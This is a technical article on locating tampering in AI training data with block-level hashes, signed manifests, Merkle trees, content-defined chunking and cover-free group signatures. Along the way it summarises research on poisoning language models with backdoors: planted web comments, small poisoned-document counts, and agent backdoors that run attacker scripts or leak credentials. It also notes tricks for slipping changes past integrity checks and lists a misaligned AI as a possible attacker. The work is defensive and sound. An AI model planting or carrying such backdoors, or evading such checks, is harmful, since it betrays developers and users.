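# Locating tampering in AI training datasets with block-level signatures and provenance records

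## How training data get altered and what signatures can show

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from a training dataset, which can contain billions of examples. Each example is a record, such as the text of a web page or a photograph with its label. Between collection and training, a dataset passes through many programs, disks and organisations, and someone may change it at any of those points.

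Hash functions and digital signatures are standard cryptographic tools for detecting tampering. A hash function condenses data into a short value that changes when the data change, and a digital signature ties that value to whoever holds a secret key. Applying them to a dataset as a whole shows that something has changed but little else. Block-level schemes apply both tools to smaller units, so a person checking the dataset can also locate the change (localisation). A block may be one record, a fixed run of bytes, a whole file, or a minibatch, the small batch of records a model processes in one training step.

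### Where a dataset can change

Language model developers usually start with a crawl, a mass download of web pages. Common Crawl is the best-known public one. Developers extract the plain text, remove duplicates and low-quality pages, merge the rest with other sources, and store the result, often in several copies. During training, a program reads the stored files and feeds them to the model in shuffled minibatches.

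An outsider can tamper with training data before it is collected by posting text on the web. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text posted in public comment sections would end up in a training dataset. They found such sections on 3.4% of 181,857 crawled pages. In downloaded copies of these pages, they replaced real comments with their own text, then ran the copies through the extraction and filtering steps used to build Dolma 3, an open dataset. Extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages that came through extraction also passed the filters. Together, these rates imply that about 0.13% of crawled pages would carry a planted comment into the final dataset, so an attacker who wanted 250 planted documents there would have to try about 190,000 pages. Most of those pages have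 no comment section, so the attacker would need only about 6,300 successful posts. Text in programmatic advertisements never reached the extracted text.

At least one outsider seems to have done something similar to a real product. *AI Integrity*, a policy report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes a security researcher who planted a hidden weakness in DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model, by placing malicious text in public code repositories in 2025.

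To alter data after collection, an attacker needs access to a machine or an account. An intruder who can write to the storage server can edit 250 records directly, and if the filters have already run, they won't catch the edits. Anthropic has argued that attackers' main difficulty is getting their text into a training dataset at all, rather than producing enough of it, and a compromised host removes that difficulty. In *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, Stokes, England and Kane (2021) also identify threats from insiders and from attackers who modify data in transit over a network. They observe that people copy training data widely with weak authentication, rarely more than an MD5 hash, an old type, on a website. Merging and filtering also give an insider some cover, because they change the data legitimately and nobody expects the output to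 match the input.

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) lists foreign hackers, company employees and a misaligned AI system as possible attackers. In May 2025, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) published guidance from US security agencies and their allies that recommends digital signatures and provenance tracking, among other measures, for securing AI data.

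### How few records are enough

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data to change how the trained model behaves. A common aim is to create a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a certain phrase or circumstance, called the trigger, makes it do what the attacker chose. Earlier researchers tended to assume that the attacker controls a fixed share of the dataset, such as 0.1%. In a dataset of a billion records, that is a million records, which few attackers could supply.

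Souly, Rando and colleagues tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, so the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every configuration with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 random tokens, so that a model could learn to produce gibberish after the trigger.

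Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is high when a text is improbable token by token, as gibberish is. They counted a backdoor as working if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size finished training with rises above 200, but the attack failed with 100. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training text; for the smallest model, the share was 0.0035%. In fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference to how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

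Souly and colleagues studied a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish, which is an easy behavior to teach. They did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

Later work supports the idea that a backdoor takes a constant number of poisoned examples, but gives less support to the figure of 250. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) puts the threshold for one fine-tuning backdoor at about 50 examples, across datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor that makes a software agent leak its user's credentials. Across 161 fine-tuning runs, whether the backdoor took hold depended on the number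 of poisoned examples rather than their share of the dataset, and it never took hold with fewer than 750.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, in which the poison had to survive a full course of clean later training and then make a command-line agent download and run an attacker's script. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack succeeded 0% of the time at all three model sizes, from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. With 2,500 documents, a single run at 4 billion parameters produced a model that issued the malicious command in at least one of 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts. Poisoning 0.1% of the corpus, on the order of 500,000 documents, raised that rate to about 92% with the more effective of two triggers.

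Some of these runs cast doubt on the constant count for this behaviour. With the weaker trigger, 50,000 poisoned documents gave 20.8% in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens, but only 0.8% in the 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion. This is only weak evidence, because each figure comes from one run and results varied a good deal between seeds. The poisoned share clearly does matter for a different kind of harm, the general loss of quality on clean text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this loss and found that it grows roughly as a power of the poisoned fraction.

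An attacker needs anywhere from about 50 to hundreds of thousands of records, depending on the behaviour and the stage of training. Defenders don't know which attack to expect, so they have to plan for the low end. If an attacker has altered 250 records in a billion, an auditor who compares a random million with trusted originals has about a 22% chance of finding at least one altered record. Raising that chance to 95% takes a sample of about 12 million, and finding one altered record still leaves the other 249 in place. A useful scheme therefore has to cover every record and point to the few hundred that changed. It can still be useful if it misses some of them. In the experiments of Souly and colleagues, 100 documents were too few for the attack to work, so removing 150 of the 250 might be enough to stop it.

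### Hashes, signatures and records of origin

A *hash*, or digest, is a short fixed-length value that a public function computes from data of any length. The widely used function SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. Capitalizing the first letter of "hello" changes the start of its SHA-256 hash from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3.

A hash function is *collision resistant* if nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash. Such pairs must exist, since there are more possible inputs than hashes, but the best general search for one in SHA-256 takes about 2<sup>128</sup> computations. MD5 is not collision resistant, and researchers have been able to produce colliding pairs since 2004. A dishonest contributor could prepare two records with the same MD5 hash, one harmless and one poisoned, and submit the harmless one. If the contributor swapped in the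 poisoned record after the dataset's owner published the hashes, every later check against those hashes would still pass.

A *digital signature* uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. If a university signs the hash of a dataset with its private key, a company that downloads the dataset can recompute the hash and use the public key to confirm that the university signed that hash. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly forge a valid signature for a different hash.

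A *manifest* is a signed file that lists the hashes of a dataset's parts and gives facts about their origin. A manifest for a set of film reviews might give the collector's name, the date, the licence and one hash per file. In VAMP, the system that Stokes, England and Kane built, a manifest holds either one hash of the whole dataset or one for each fixed-length chunk. It can be stored inside the dataset file or separately.

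An *attestation* is a signed statement about a dataset or a processing step. For example, a contractor might sign a statement that it removed duplicates from the file with hash A and obtained the file with hash B. The signature proves that the contractor made the statement, but not that the statement is true.

*Provenance* is the record of where data came from and what people did to them. For example, it might show that a review was crawled from a certain forum page on 3 March, extracted with version 2 of a certain program, and then passed through the contractor's deduplication. Attestations can form such a history when the output hash in one party's statement matches the input hash in the next party's.

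### Four questions about ten records

Someone who suspects tampering wants to know whether the data changed, where they changed, who had signed them, and whether anyone can restore the original. A scheme may answer one of these questions without answering the others.

Suppose a file contains ten film reviews, each labeled "positive" or "negative", and the collector publishes a single SHA-256 hash of the file. Later somebody flips the label of review 7. A user who recomputes the hash gets a different value and knows that the file has changed, but not which reviews were altered or how many, because one flipped label and ten rewritten reviews both produce a hash with no visible relation to the old one. Any of the 2<sup>10</sup> − 1 = 1,023 possible sets of altered reviews could explain the mismatch. If the file held a billion records, the user could only discard all of them or compare the file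 with a clean copy.

A bare hash also does not identify anyone. An intruder who can change both the file and the web page that displays its hash can replace both, so the user's check will wrongly show that the data have not changed. If the collector signs the hash, the intruder can still compute a new one but cannot sign it with the collector's key. The signature tells the user who vouched for the original file, but not who altered it.

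If the collector hashes each review separately and puts all ten hashes into a signed manifest, the user finds nine matches and one mismatch, which shows that the change is in review 7. Hashing each record separately is the simplest arrangement. Others, such as Merkle trees, which combine many hashes under a single top value, reduce what the user has to keep.

The user can't restore the review from its hash alone, because nobody can turn a 32-byte hash back into a paragraph of text. If the user suspects that only the label changed, they can put "negative" back, hash the record again and see whether the value now matches. Such guessing works only when there are few possible originals. Otherwise, someone must have kept a clean copy. Because the signatures show which review changed, the user needs to fetch only one review instead of ten, and can use the signed hash to confirm that the copy is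 the right one.

### The usual assumptions

All of this holds only if the hash function is sound, the private keys have not leaked, and the machine doing the checking is trustworthy. For VAMP, Stokes and colleagues assume the security of the operating system on every computer involved, the manifest database, the software tools, the hash functions, and the certificate authorities, which are organisations that confirm who owns each public key.

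These are strong assumptions for a system meant to stop insiders. An employee who holds the signing key can alter review 7 and sign a new manifest that passes every check, and an intruder on the checking machine can make it report success whatever the data contain. Still, the assumptions are easier to meet than protecting every copy of the data, because a key fits into one well-guarded device, whereas copies of a large dataset sit on the disks of many organisations.

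The protection also depends on when the data are signed. Schneier on Security's *AI Agents Need Data Integrity* distinguishes input integrity, the quality and authenticity of data as they enter a system, from storage integrity, the correctness of data as they are stored and transmitted. A signature the collector makes after the crawl protects only storage integrity. If an attacker planted a comment on a web page before the crawl, the collector signs it along with everything else.

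## Splitting a dataset into blocks and hashing each one

A signed manifest with one hash per block, like the one for the ten film reviews, is the simplest way to locate a change. In practice, a billion records make a very long list, and the comparison fails if the two sides disagree about where each block ends.

### Signed lists in VAMP

Stokes and colleagues call the link between a manifest and its data a binding, and their preprint on VAMP describes three kinds. A static binding is one SHA-2 hash of a whole object, which suits a small dataset, a program or a finished model. A fixed-length chunk binding splits a large file into consecutive chunks with the same number of bytes, and the manifest lists their hashes in order. A box-based binding lets each chunk start anywhere in the file and have any length.

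The box-based binding came from an earlier system for media files, and Stokes and colleagues extended it so that a chunk could match a minibatch. Fixed-length chunks don't work for text such as film reviews, because one set of 64 reviews rarely takes up the same number of bytes as the next. Even in a binary format with minibatches of equal length, fixed-length chunks can be misaligned because the first minibatch follows a header whose size varies. With one hash per minibatch, a training program can check each minibatch just before using it, and repeat the check on every pass through the data. In the published version of the paper, Stokes and colleagues use a fourth binding, called offset-length, to match chunks to minibatches, and keep the box-based one for media files.

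When hashing by minibatch, the signer has to compute a separate set of hashes for every minibatch size that someone might use, because developers often choose the size by experiment. For a billion records and sizes of 32, 64, 128 and 256, that comes to about 59 million hashes, or 1.9 GB. The method also assumes that training shuffles whole minibatches and keeps the records inside them together. If a program shuffles individual records, each minibatch contains records from all over the file, and none of the signed hashes will match.

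Stokes and colleagues wrote VAMP mainly in C#, as a web service on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and tested it with Microsoft's ML.NET library. They report no measurements of how precisely VAMP locates tampering, but its design should narrow a change down to the altered chunk, because only that chunk's hash check fails. They also give no figures for the time or storage the check would take on a large dataset.

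The signature on a manifest covers its full list of hashes, so a user who wants to check one record must first obtain every other record's hash.

### Building a Merkle tree

A Merkle tree lets a user check one record against a single signed value. To build one over the ten film reviews from the earlier example, the collector would proceed as follows:

1. Put a byte with the value 0 in front of each review and hash the result. This gives ten leaf hashes.
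2. Join the leaf hashes of reviews 1 and 2, put a byte with the value 1 in front, and hash again. Do the same for 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 and 9–10.
3. Combine 1–2 with 3–4, and 5–6 with 7–8, in the same way. The hash for 9–10 has no partner yet and stays as it is.
4. Combine 1–4 with 5–8.
5. Combine 1–8 with 9–10. The result is the root.

These rules come from *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), a specification for public logs of website certificates. In formulas, a leaf is H(0 ‖ record) and every other node is H(1 ‖ left ‖ right), where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining end to end. The finished tree has 19 hashes, and the collector signs only the root. Flipping the label of review 7 changes five of the 19 hashes: the leaf for review 7, the hashes for 7–8, 5–8 and 1–8, and the root.

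An *inclusion proof* for review 7 consists of the four hashes that a user needs to compute the root from that review: the leaf hash of review 8, then the hashes for reviews 5–6, 1–4 and 9–10. The user hashes review 7, combines the result with each of the four in turn, and compares the final value with the signed root. If they match, the collector's dataset contained exactly this review in this position. The user does not need to have the other nine reviews or trust whoever supplied the four hashes.

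*RFC 9162* requires the leading 0 and 1 bytes, which are easy to leave out. Without them, an attacker could join each pair of leaf hashes into a 64-byte string and present the five strings as a dataset of five records. The records would be gibberish, but their root would equal the root of the ten reviews, so every check against the signed root would pass.

A subtler problem arises when a level of the tree has an odd number of nodes. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) commits to training documents with a Merkle tree that duplicates the last node of such levels, so the documents A, B, C have the same root as A, B, C, C. In a dataset of 3 × 2<sup>28</sup> records (about 805 million), someone could repeat the final third, 268 million records, without changing the root. Carrying the unpaired node up unchanged, as in step 3, avoids the problem, and so does signing the number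 of records along with the root.

A root also protects only the data used to compute the leaves. For their record of the training run, Xu and colleagues compute a second root from the documents' ID numbers alone. An attacker could rewrite every document without changing that root, as long as the IDs stayed the same. Anyone relying on this record would also need the first tree, which is computed from the documents themselves.

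### Finding one altered record in a billion

A user with a suspect copy can rebuild the tree and compare its root with the signed one. The program can combine hashes as it reads the records, so it never holds more than 31 hashes at once, even for 2<sup>30</sup> records (about 1.07 billion). If the roots differ, the user learns only that something changed, just as with a single hash of the whole file. To locate the change, the user needs reference hashes, which are hashes saved from the original tree.

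With the reference hashes, the user can work down from the root. In the ten-review example, the hash for reviews 9–10 matches its reference, but the hash for 1–8 does not. Below that, the user finds mismatches at 5–8, then 7–8, and finally review 7, while the other hash compared at each level matches. For 2<sup>30</sup> records, the tree has 30 levels below the root, so comparing two hashes at each level takes at most 60 comparisons to find one altered record. Finding 250 altered records, which were enough for the backdoor of Souly and colleagues, takes at most about 11,500 comparisons.

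The reference hashes can come from an untrusted source, because the user can check them against the signed root. The user first joins the references for blocks 1–8 and 9–10, hashes the result and checks that it equals the signed root. The user then checks the references for 1–4 and 5–8 against the reference for 1–8 in the same way, and so on down the tree. A false reference hash would fail the check at its own level.

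The main drawback of keeping references is the storage they need. At 32 bytes per hash, the leaf hashes of 2<sup>30</sup> records take up about 34 GB. Keeping the inner nodes too doubles that, though anyone can recompute them from the leaves. A signer can save space by discarding the lower levels. If each of the lowest stored nodes covers 1,024 records, the references shrink to about 34 MB, but one altered record makes all 1,024 records under its node suspect. With 250 altered records scattered through the dataset, at most 256,000 would be suspect, or 0.02% of the total, and a developer could drop them all. Group-testing signatures instead save space by hashing overlapping groups of records.

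The 60 comparisons take little work compared with computing the suspect copy's tree, which requires reading and hashing every byte of the copy. If the records average 4 KiB (4,096 bytes), that is 4.4 TB, or about 73 minutes of hashing at one gigabyte per second. Several machines can share the job. Reusing hashes that the storage server computed earlier is unsafe, because an intruder who controls the server could alter the records and leave the old hashes in place.

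Once a program has hashed every record, it could also compare all the leaf hashes directly with the 34 GB list, which would take little time compared with reading the data. Working down the tree helps most when the suspect copy and the reference hashes are on different machines, because the checker then needs to fetch only 60 reference hashes, fewer than 2,000 bytes, instead of 34 GB. An inclusion proof is similarly small for a user who wants to check one record, at 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. Inclusion proofs are a poor way to check a whole dataset, because separate proofs for all 2<sup>30</sup> records would total about a terabyte.

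This assumes that every record is still in its original position. If somebody deletes review 1, the pairs become 2–3, 4–5 and so on, and every hash above the leaves changes. The nine remaining leaf hashes don't change, so an auditor who has the original list of leaf hashes can still match them and see that only review 1 is missing.

*OVIG* (2026), a protocol for checking training that someone else carried out, and *PrivaDE* (2025), a protocol for data marketplaces, both include each record's index number in its leaf in the hash tree. The index ties a leaf hash to one position even when the hash is seen apart from the tree. This is useful in OVIG, where a committee has to reconstruct which records went into which minibatch. But in a dataset that people edit, deleting one record renumbers every later record and changes all their leaf hashes. Giving each record a permanent identifier instead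 of an index avoids this problem.

### Where to cut

Deletions and insertions disrupt the checks even more when the blocks are fixed runs of bytes. If an attacker changes the label "positive" to "negative", the rest of the file stays in place because both words have eight letters, and only one block fails its check. Changing "truck" to "car" removes two bytes, so every later block starts two bytes further into the original text. *Accelerating Data Chunking in Deduplication Systems using Vector Instructions* (2025) notes that a single added byte is enough to make all subsequent blocks look different.

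The check still detects the change, but it locates only the first altered chunk. An attacker can easily exploit this by altering 250 records in the middle of a file and then adding a space near the beginning. Almost every chunk then fails, and the auditor can't tell which ones contain the altered records. VAMP's box-based binding is vulnerable to the same attack if the checker looks for each box at exactly its recorded starting point.

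One remedy, *content-defined chunking*, comes from storage systems designed to avoid storing the same data twice. It places the cuts according to the bytes themselves, so the cuts move with the text. Hugging Face's *Content-Defined Chunking Algorithm* describes the version used on the company's platform for sharing models and datasets. A program reads the file byte by byte and maintains a 64-bit number. For each byte, it doubles the number, adds a constant looked up in a 256-entry table, and drops any overflow. It ends the chunk when the top 16 bits of the number are all zero. In random-looking data, the chance of this is 1 in 65,536 at each byte, so chunks average roughly 64 KiB. The program never cuts before 8 KiB and always cuts at 128 KiB.

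Repeated doubling pushes old bytes out of the number, so the number depends only on the last 64 bytes. An inserted byte can therefore change where the program cuts just after it, but beyond that the program reads the same bytes as before and usually cuts in the same places. In Hugging Face's example, a user modifies a few kilobytes of a 20 GB file, and only a handful of chunks change.

Size limits make the cuts depend partly on position, which matters when the person making the edit is an attacker. In a long stretch of one repeated byte, the number settles on a single value, and unless that value happens to start with 16 zeros, the program cuts only when it reaches 128 KiB. Those forced cuts are at fixed distances from the start of the stretch, so an insertion moves all of them. Gregoriadis, Balduf and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Content-Defined Chunking Algorithms for Data Deduplication*,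 observe that minimum and maximum sizes contradict the basic idea of the method. According to *The Chonkers Algorithm* (2025), the common fast algorithms cannot rule out shifted cuts arbitrarily far beyond a local edit. An older method, Rabin fingerprinting, always cuts identical content identically but does not guarantee chunk sizes, so a hostile input can produce very large or very small chunks. The paper presents an algorithm that strictly limits both chunk size and how far an edit can shift the cuts. Those guarantees seem worth having for signed data, where an attacker may choose the input, even if storage systems manage well without them.

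The signer and checker must also use the same algorithm and settings. Gregoriadis and colleagues found that a formula widely used to configure one popular algorithm, AE, was wrong and produced chunks 13–39% smaller than intended. A signed list would then need 15–64% more hashes than planned. *XET* (Denis, 2025), an informational working document for the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes the same storage design as Hugging Face's. It requires every program to use the same lookup table and to produce identical chunks from identical input. XET combines the chunk hashes into a tree whose branches also depend on content. A group of hashes ends wherever a hash is divisible by four, subject to a minimum of two members and a maximum of nine, so the group boundaries should soon match the old ones again after an insertion. XET is designed to save storage and bandwidth and does not sign the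 data, but a dataset's owner could sign the file hash it produces.

The other remedy is to hash each record separately. A program finds the records by their separators, so an inserted byte changes only the hash of the record that contains it. An auditor can then identify which records to inspect, remove or replace, whereas a 64 KiB chunk may begin in the middle of a record. The table compares the options for 2<sup>30</sup> records of 4 KiB each.

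| Block | Hashes | Size of the list | Records under suspicion after one same-length edit | Blocks that fail after one inserted byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dataset | 1 | 32 bytes | all | the only one |
| Fixed chunk of 1 MiB | 4.2 million | 134 MB | 256 | that chunk and all later ones |
| Minibatch of 64 records, at recorded offsets | 16.8 million | 537 MB | 64 | that minibatch and all later ones |
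| Content-defined chunk of about 64 KiB | about 67 million | about 2.1 GB | about 16 | usually one or two |
| Record | 1.07 billion | 34 GB | 1 | usually one |

Storing a 32-byte hash for each 4 KiB record adds less than 1% to the size of the dataset. The addition is negligible for photographs but about a third for 100-byte posts, so a signer may prefer to group posts into larger blocks.

Record-level hashing misses anything outside the records, such as the header that names the columns in many data files. An attacker who swaps two column names can change the meaning of every record without altering any of them, so the header needs its own hash. The signer also has to decide what counts as part of a record. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), each leaf covers the example, its label and its metadata (the source, the licence and a hash that describes the preprocessing). If someone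 corrects a licence in such a dataset, the record fails its check, even though the model would learn the same thing from it.

### Agreeing on the bytes

A hash function works on bytes, and the same content can be encoded as bytes in many ways. On 30 January 2023, GitHub changed the compression settings for the archives it generates from its users' projects. GitHub's *Git archive checksums may change* (2023) explained that archives could now have different checksums even though their contents were unchanged. People who had recorded the old hashes saw mismatches, and GitHub reversed the change. GitHub's *Update on the future stability of source code archives and hashes* explains that the hashes could change because GitHub deletes these archives after a time and creates them again.

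Recompressing a file, converting it to another format, or loading and saving it with a different program can change its bytes without changing the data. Every block may then fail its hash check, and the false alarms would hide a real attack. Signers therefore hash a *canonical form*, a single agreed way of writing each record as bytes. For compressed files, the first step is to hash the decompressed contents.

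Text records often come in JSON, which stores a record as named fields. One program may write the label before the text and another after it, and their spacing may differ. Any program that reads JSON will treat the results as equal, but their hashes will differ. *RFC 8785* defines a canonical form for JSON that sorts the fields into a fixed order and prescribes how to write each value. VAMP's manifests use canonical forms too, because a change in spacing would also invalidate a manifest's signature. A canonical form should also mark where each field ends. If a program joins an ID and a label without a separator, ID 12 with label 3 gives the same bytes as ID 1 with label 23.

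The hash cannot detect any difference that the canonical form removes. For example, if spaces are stripped from the end of each line before hashing, an attacker could add three spaces to the end of certain lines as a trigger, and every hash would still match. If the training program then reads the file without converting it to canonical form, the spaces would be in the training data. The safest approach is to train on the canonical bytes, because they are exactly what the signer hashed.

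Some conversions change data in ways that a canonical form can't undo. Saving a photograph again as a JPEG slightly changes its pixels, so the hash mismatch reflects a real but harmless change. Whoever converts the images has to hash and sign the new files, and can link them to the old ones with another record, which VAMP calls a transformation manifest.

### A worked design for labelled audio

*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) combines an attack on a labelled dataset with a record-level Merkle tree. The dataset, MELAUDIS, contains about 9,600 recordings of single vehicles at intersections in Melbourne. Cars make up 84.4% of the recordings and trucks 2.7% (about 260). A small neural network learns to identify vehicle type from a spectrogram, an image of the sound's frequencies over time. Trained on clean data, it is right 87.6% of the time.

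For the attack, Dahme relabelled 48 truck recordings as cars, which is 0.5% of the dataset, and left the audio alone. Over three training runs, the resulting models classified 95.7% of the trucks in the test data as cars, compared with about 0% for the clean model. Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Dahme points out that this kind of attack is hard to notice in principle. Getting every truck wrong lowers overall accuracy by at most the trucks' share of the test data, here about 3 percentage points, and a developer who looks only at overall accuracy may take that drop for random variation.

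The 0.5% figure makes the attack look more efficient than it is. The training set has only about 182 trucks, so the attacker changed roughly a quarter of that class, as Dahme acknowledges. The unchanged accuracy is also a little odd, because misclassifying nearly all the trucks should lower it by about 2.6 points if the clean model recognised them well. The clean model may already have mistaken many of them for some other vehicle. One of the larger attacks supposedly flipped 192 truck labels, more than the training set contains, so at least one of those counts must be wrong or loosely rounded. The case for hashing the labels still holds, because an attacker who can edit a label file can change a quarter of a small class as easily as a single entry.

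In a variant of the attack, Dahme also stamped a white square of 12 × 12 pixels into the corner of each poisoned spectrogram as a trigger. The model misclassified 94.87% of trucks both with and without the square.

Dahme's defence computes one leaf per recording:

leaf = SHA-256(identifier ‖ label ‖ hash of the audio file ‖ hash of the spectrogram file)

Hashing only the audio files would not detect the first attack, which flipped labels and left the audio unchanged. Here each leaf includes the label, so flipping a label changes the leaf and the root. Adding the white square would also change the spectrogram's hash. Each recording keeps its identifier, so deleting one recording does not change the leaves of the others. The dataset's owner signs the root with ML-DSA-65, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Before training, a program recomputes the root and stops if it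 does not match the signed one. Dahme shows the program rejecting a poisoned manifest.

If the program copies the two file hashes from the manifest, it will detect a flipped label but miss a replaced recording. To catch both, it has to read and hash the files again.

Dahme reports that the program stops but does not describe finding the altered recordings. The design would allow this, since comparing the stored leaf hashes with the recomputed ones would single out the 48 that changed, and the hashes for all 9,600 recordings take up only about 307 KB. The owner could also repair the labels without a backup. There are six types of vehicle, so each altered recording has five other possible labels, and trying them all would take at most 240 hashes.

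## Locating altered blocks with fewer stored hashes

To find altered records with a Merkle tree, a verifier needs a copy of the original leaf hashes, about 34 GB for 2<sup>30</sup> records. A signer can store far fewer hashes by hashing overlapping groups of records instead, but must decide in advance how many altered records the hashes should be able to locate.

*Group testing* dates from the Second World War, when testers looking for syphilis mixed drops from several blood samples and tested the mixture, so one clean result cleared everyone in the pool. *Indexing Information for Data Forensics* (Goodrich, Atallah and Tamassia, 2006) applied the method to stored data, so that an investigator could find out, for example, which grade a student had changed in a university's database. It used keyed hashes, which only the holder of a secret key can compute, so only the investigator could run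 the check. *Locating modifications in signed data for partial data integrity* (Idalino, Moura and colleagues, 2015) switched to ordinary hashes and a digital signature, which anyone can check. *Modification tolerant signature schemes* (Idalino, Moura and Adams, 2019) then proved the design secure and added a way to repair small blocks.

Group testing needs fewer tests if the tester can choose each group after seeing the previous results. Goodrich and colleagues put the best general methods for finding d bad items among n at about d log(n/d) tests when groups can be chosen this way, and d² log n when all the groups are fixed beforehand. A search down a Merkle tree chooses its groups as it goes, because each comparison determines which hashes to compare next. It takes few comparisons, but someone must store the hashes for every path the search might take. A signer who wants to store less must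 fix the groups before anyone knows which blocks will change.

### Twelve blocks in nine groups

In the 2019 paper's example, the signer divides a message into 12 blocks and puts each block into three of nine groups. Signing takes four steps:

1. Hash each block.
2. For each group, join the hashes of its blocks in order and hash the result. This gives nine group hashes.
3. Hash the whole message.
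4. Sign the list of ten hashes with any ordinary signature scheme, and publish the list with the signature.

To check a copy of the message, the user does the following:

1. Check the signature on the list, and stop if it is invalid.
2. Hash the whole copy. If the result matches the signed hash, nothing has changed and the check is over.
3. Otherwise, compute the nine group hashes from the copy and compare them with the signed ones.
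4. Clear every block that belongs to at least one matching group. The blocks that remain are the suspects.

Suppose that someone has altered blocks 3 and 12. The comparison then comes out as follows.

| Group | Blocks in the group | Group hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 4, 7, 10 | matches |
| 2 | 1, 5, 8, 11 | matches |
| 3 | 1, 6, 9, 12 | differs |
| 4 | 2, 4, 9, 11 | matches |
| 5 | 2, 5, 7, 12 | differs |
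| 6 | 2, 6, 8, 10 | matches |
| 7 | 3, 4, 8, 12 | differs |
| 8 | 3, 5, 9, 10 | differs |
| 9 | 3, 6, 7, 11 | differs |

Groups 1, 2, 4 and 6 clear ten blocks between them, and only blocks 3 and 12 remain.

This works because the groups form a *cover-free family*. An assignment of n blocks to t groups is d-cover-free if, for any block and any d other blocks, at least one group contains the first block and none of the others. Mathematicians usually write the assignment as a t × n matrix, with a 1 in row i and column j if group i contains block j, and 0 otherwise. The number d is called the tolerance, and in the example it is 2. Each block is in three groups and shares at most one of them with any other block, so two altered blocks can be in at most two of an unaltered block's three groups.

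### What the signature guarantees

If no more than d blocks have changed, the list of suspect blocks contains exactly the changed ones. Every unchanged block is in at least one group that contains no changed blocks. That group's hash matches, so the block is removed from the list. A changed block cannot be in a matching group unless someone has found two different inputs with the same hash.

If more than d blocks have changed, the list still includes all of them but may also include unchanged blocks. In the example, altering blocks 1, 3 and 12 also adds blocks 5 and 7 to the list. Altering blocks 1, 2 and 3 affects all nine groups, so the list includes all 12 blocks. The checker can always tell from the list's length whether it may include unchanged blocks. Because the list never omits a changed block, a list with d entries or fewer must be exact, and a longer one means that more than d blocks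 have changed.

Idalino and colleagues also prove that nobody can forge such a signature without breaking either the ordinary signature scheme or the hash function. Suppose an attacker produces a message that differs in more than d blocks from every message the signer has signed, and the check still accepts it. If the signer never signed the list of hashes, the attacker has forged an ordinary signature on it. If the signer did sign the list, the check has treated a changed block as unchanged, so two different inputs have the same hash. The proof works for any secure hash function and signature scheme, including ones designed to withstand quantum computers.

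Under this scheme's definition of a forgery, a message with up to d altered blocks is still valid, and the check returns "valid" together with a list of the altered blocks. If a signer set d to 504 and an attacker altered 250 records, a training program that read only the word "valid" would train on all 250. The program has to treat any non-empty list as a failure until someone has dealt with the records on it.

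### How the number of hashes grows with the tolerance

A tolerance of one altered block requires very few hashes. The signer assigns each block to a different set of groups, and each set contains about half of the groups. If one block changes, the hashes of exactly its groups fail to match, which identifies the block because no other block has the same set. With 33 groups, there are 1.17 billion different sets of 16, so 33 hashes, about 1 KB, are enough to find one altered record in a billion.

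For larger tolerances, the best known constructions need on the order of d² log n groups. The best known lower bound is on the order of (d²/log d) log n, which leaves little room for improvement as d and n grow. For a tolerance of two, *Cover-free families on graphs* (Parida and Moura, 2026) cites lower and upper bounds of 3.106 log<sub>2</sub> n and 5.512 log<sub>2</sub> n, so the minimum for a billion records is between 93 and 164 groups. The paper also shows that fewer groups suffice if the two altered blocks are always next to each other; its formula gives 57 for a billion records. That could help with a damaged disk, but an attacker has no reason to keep the changes together.

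Grouping blocks does not reduce the number of stored hashes when the tolerance d is high. In their 2015 paper, Idalino and colleagues advised using one hash per block once d reaches √n − 1. In *A proof of the strong Erdős–Frankl–Füredi cover-free conjecture*, Hu and Zhang (2026) confirm this threshold by showing that any d-cover-free family with more blocks than groups has at least (d + 1)² groups. Shortly before, Huang and Liu (2026) proved a slightly weaker bound, d² + d + 2, in *The asymptotic Erdős–Frankl–Füredi cover-free conjecture*. For a billion records, group hashes therefore save nothing at tolerances above about 31,600. Some backdoors that researchers have tested needed more poisoned documents than that.

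The 12-block example meets the new bound exactly, since (2 + 1)² = 9. It is the smallest useful case of a geometric construction that Huang and Liu describe, in which each group is a point and each block is a line. Two distinct lines share at most one point, so d other lines cannot cover a line that has more than d points.

### Applying it to a billion records

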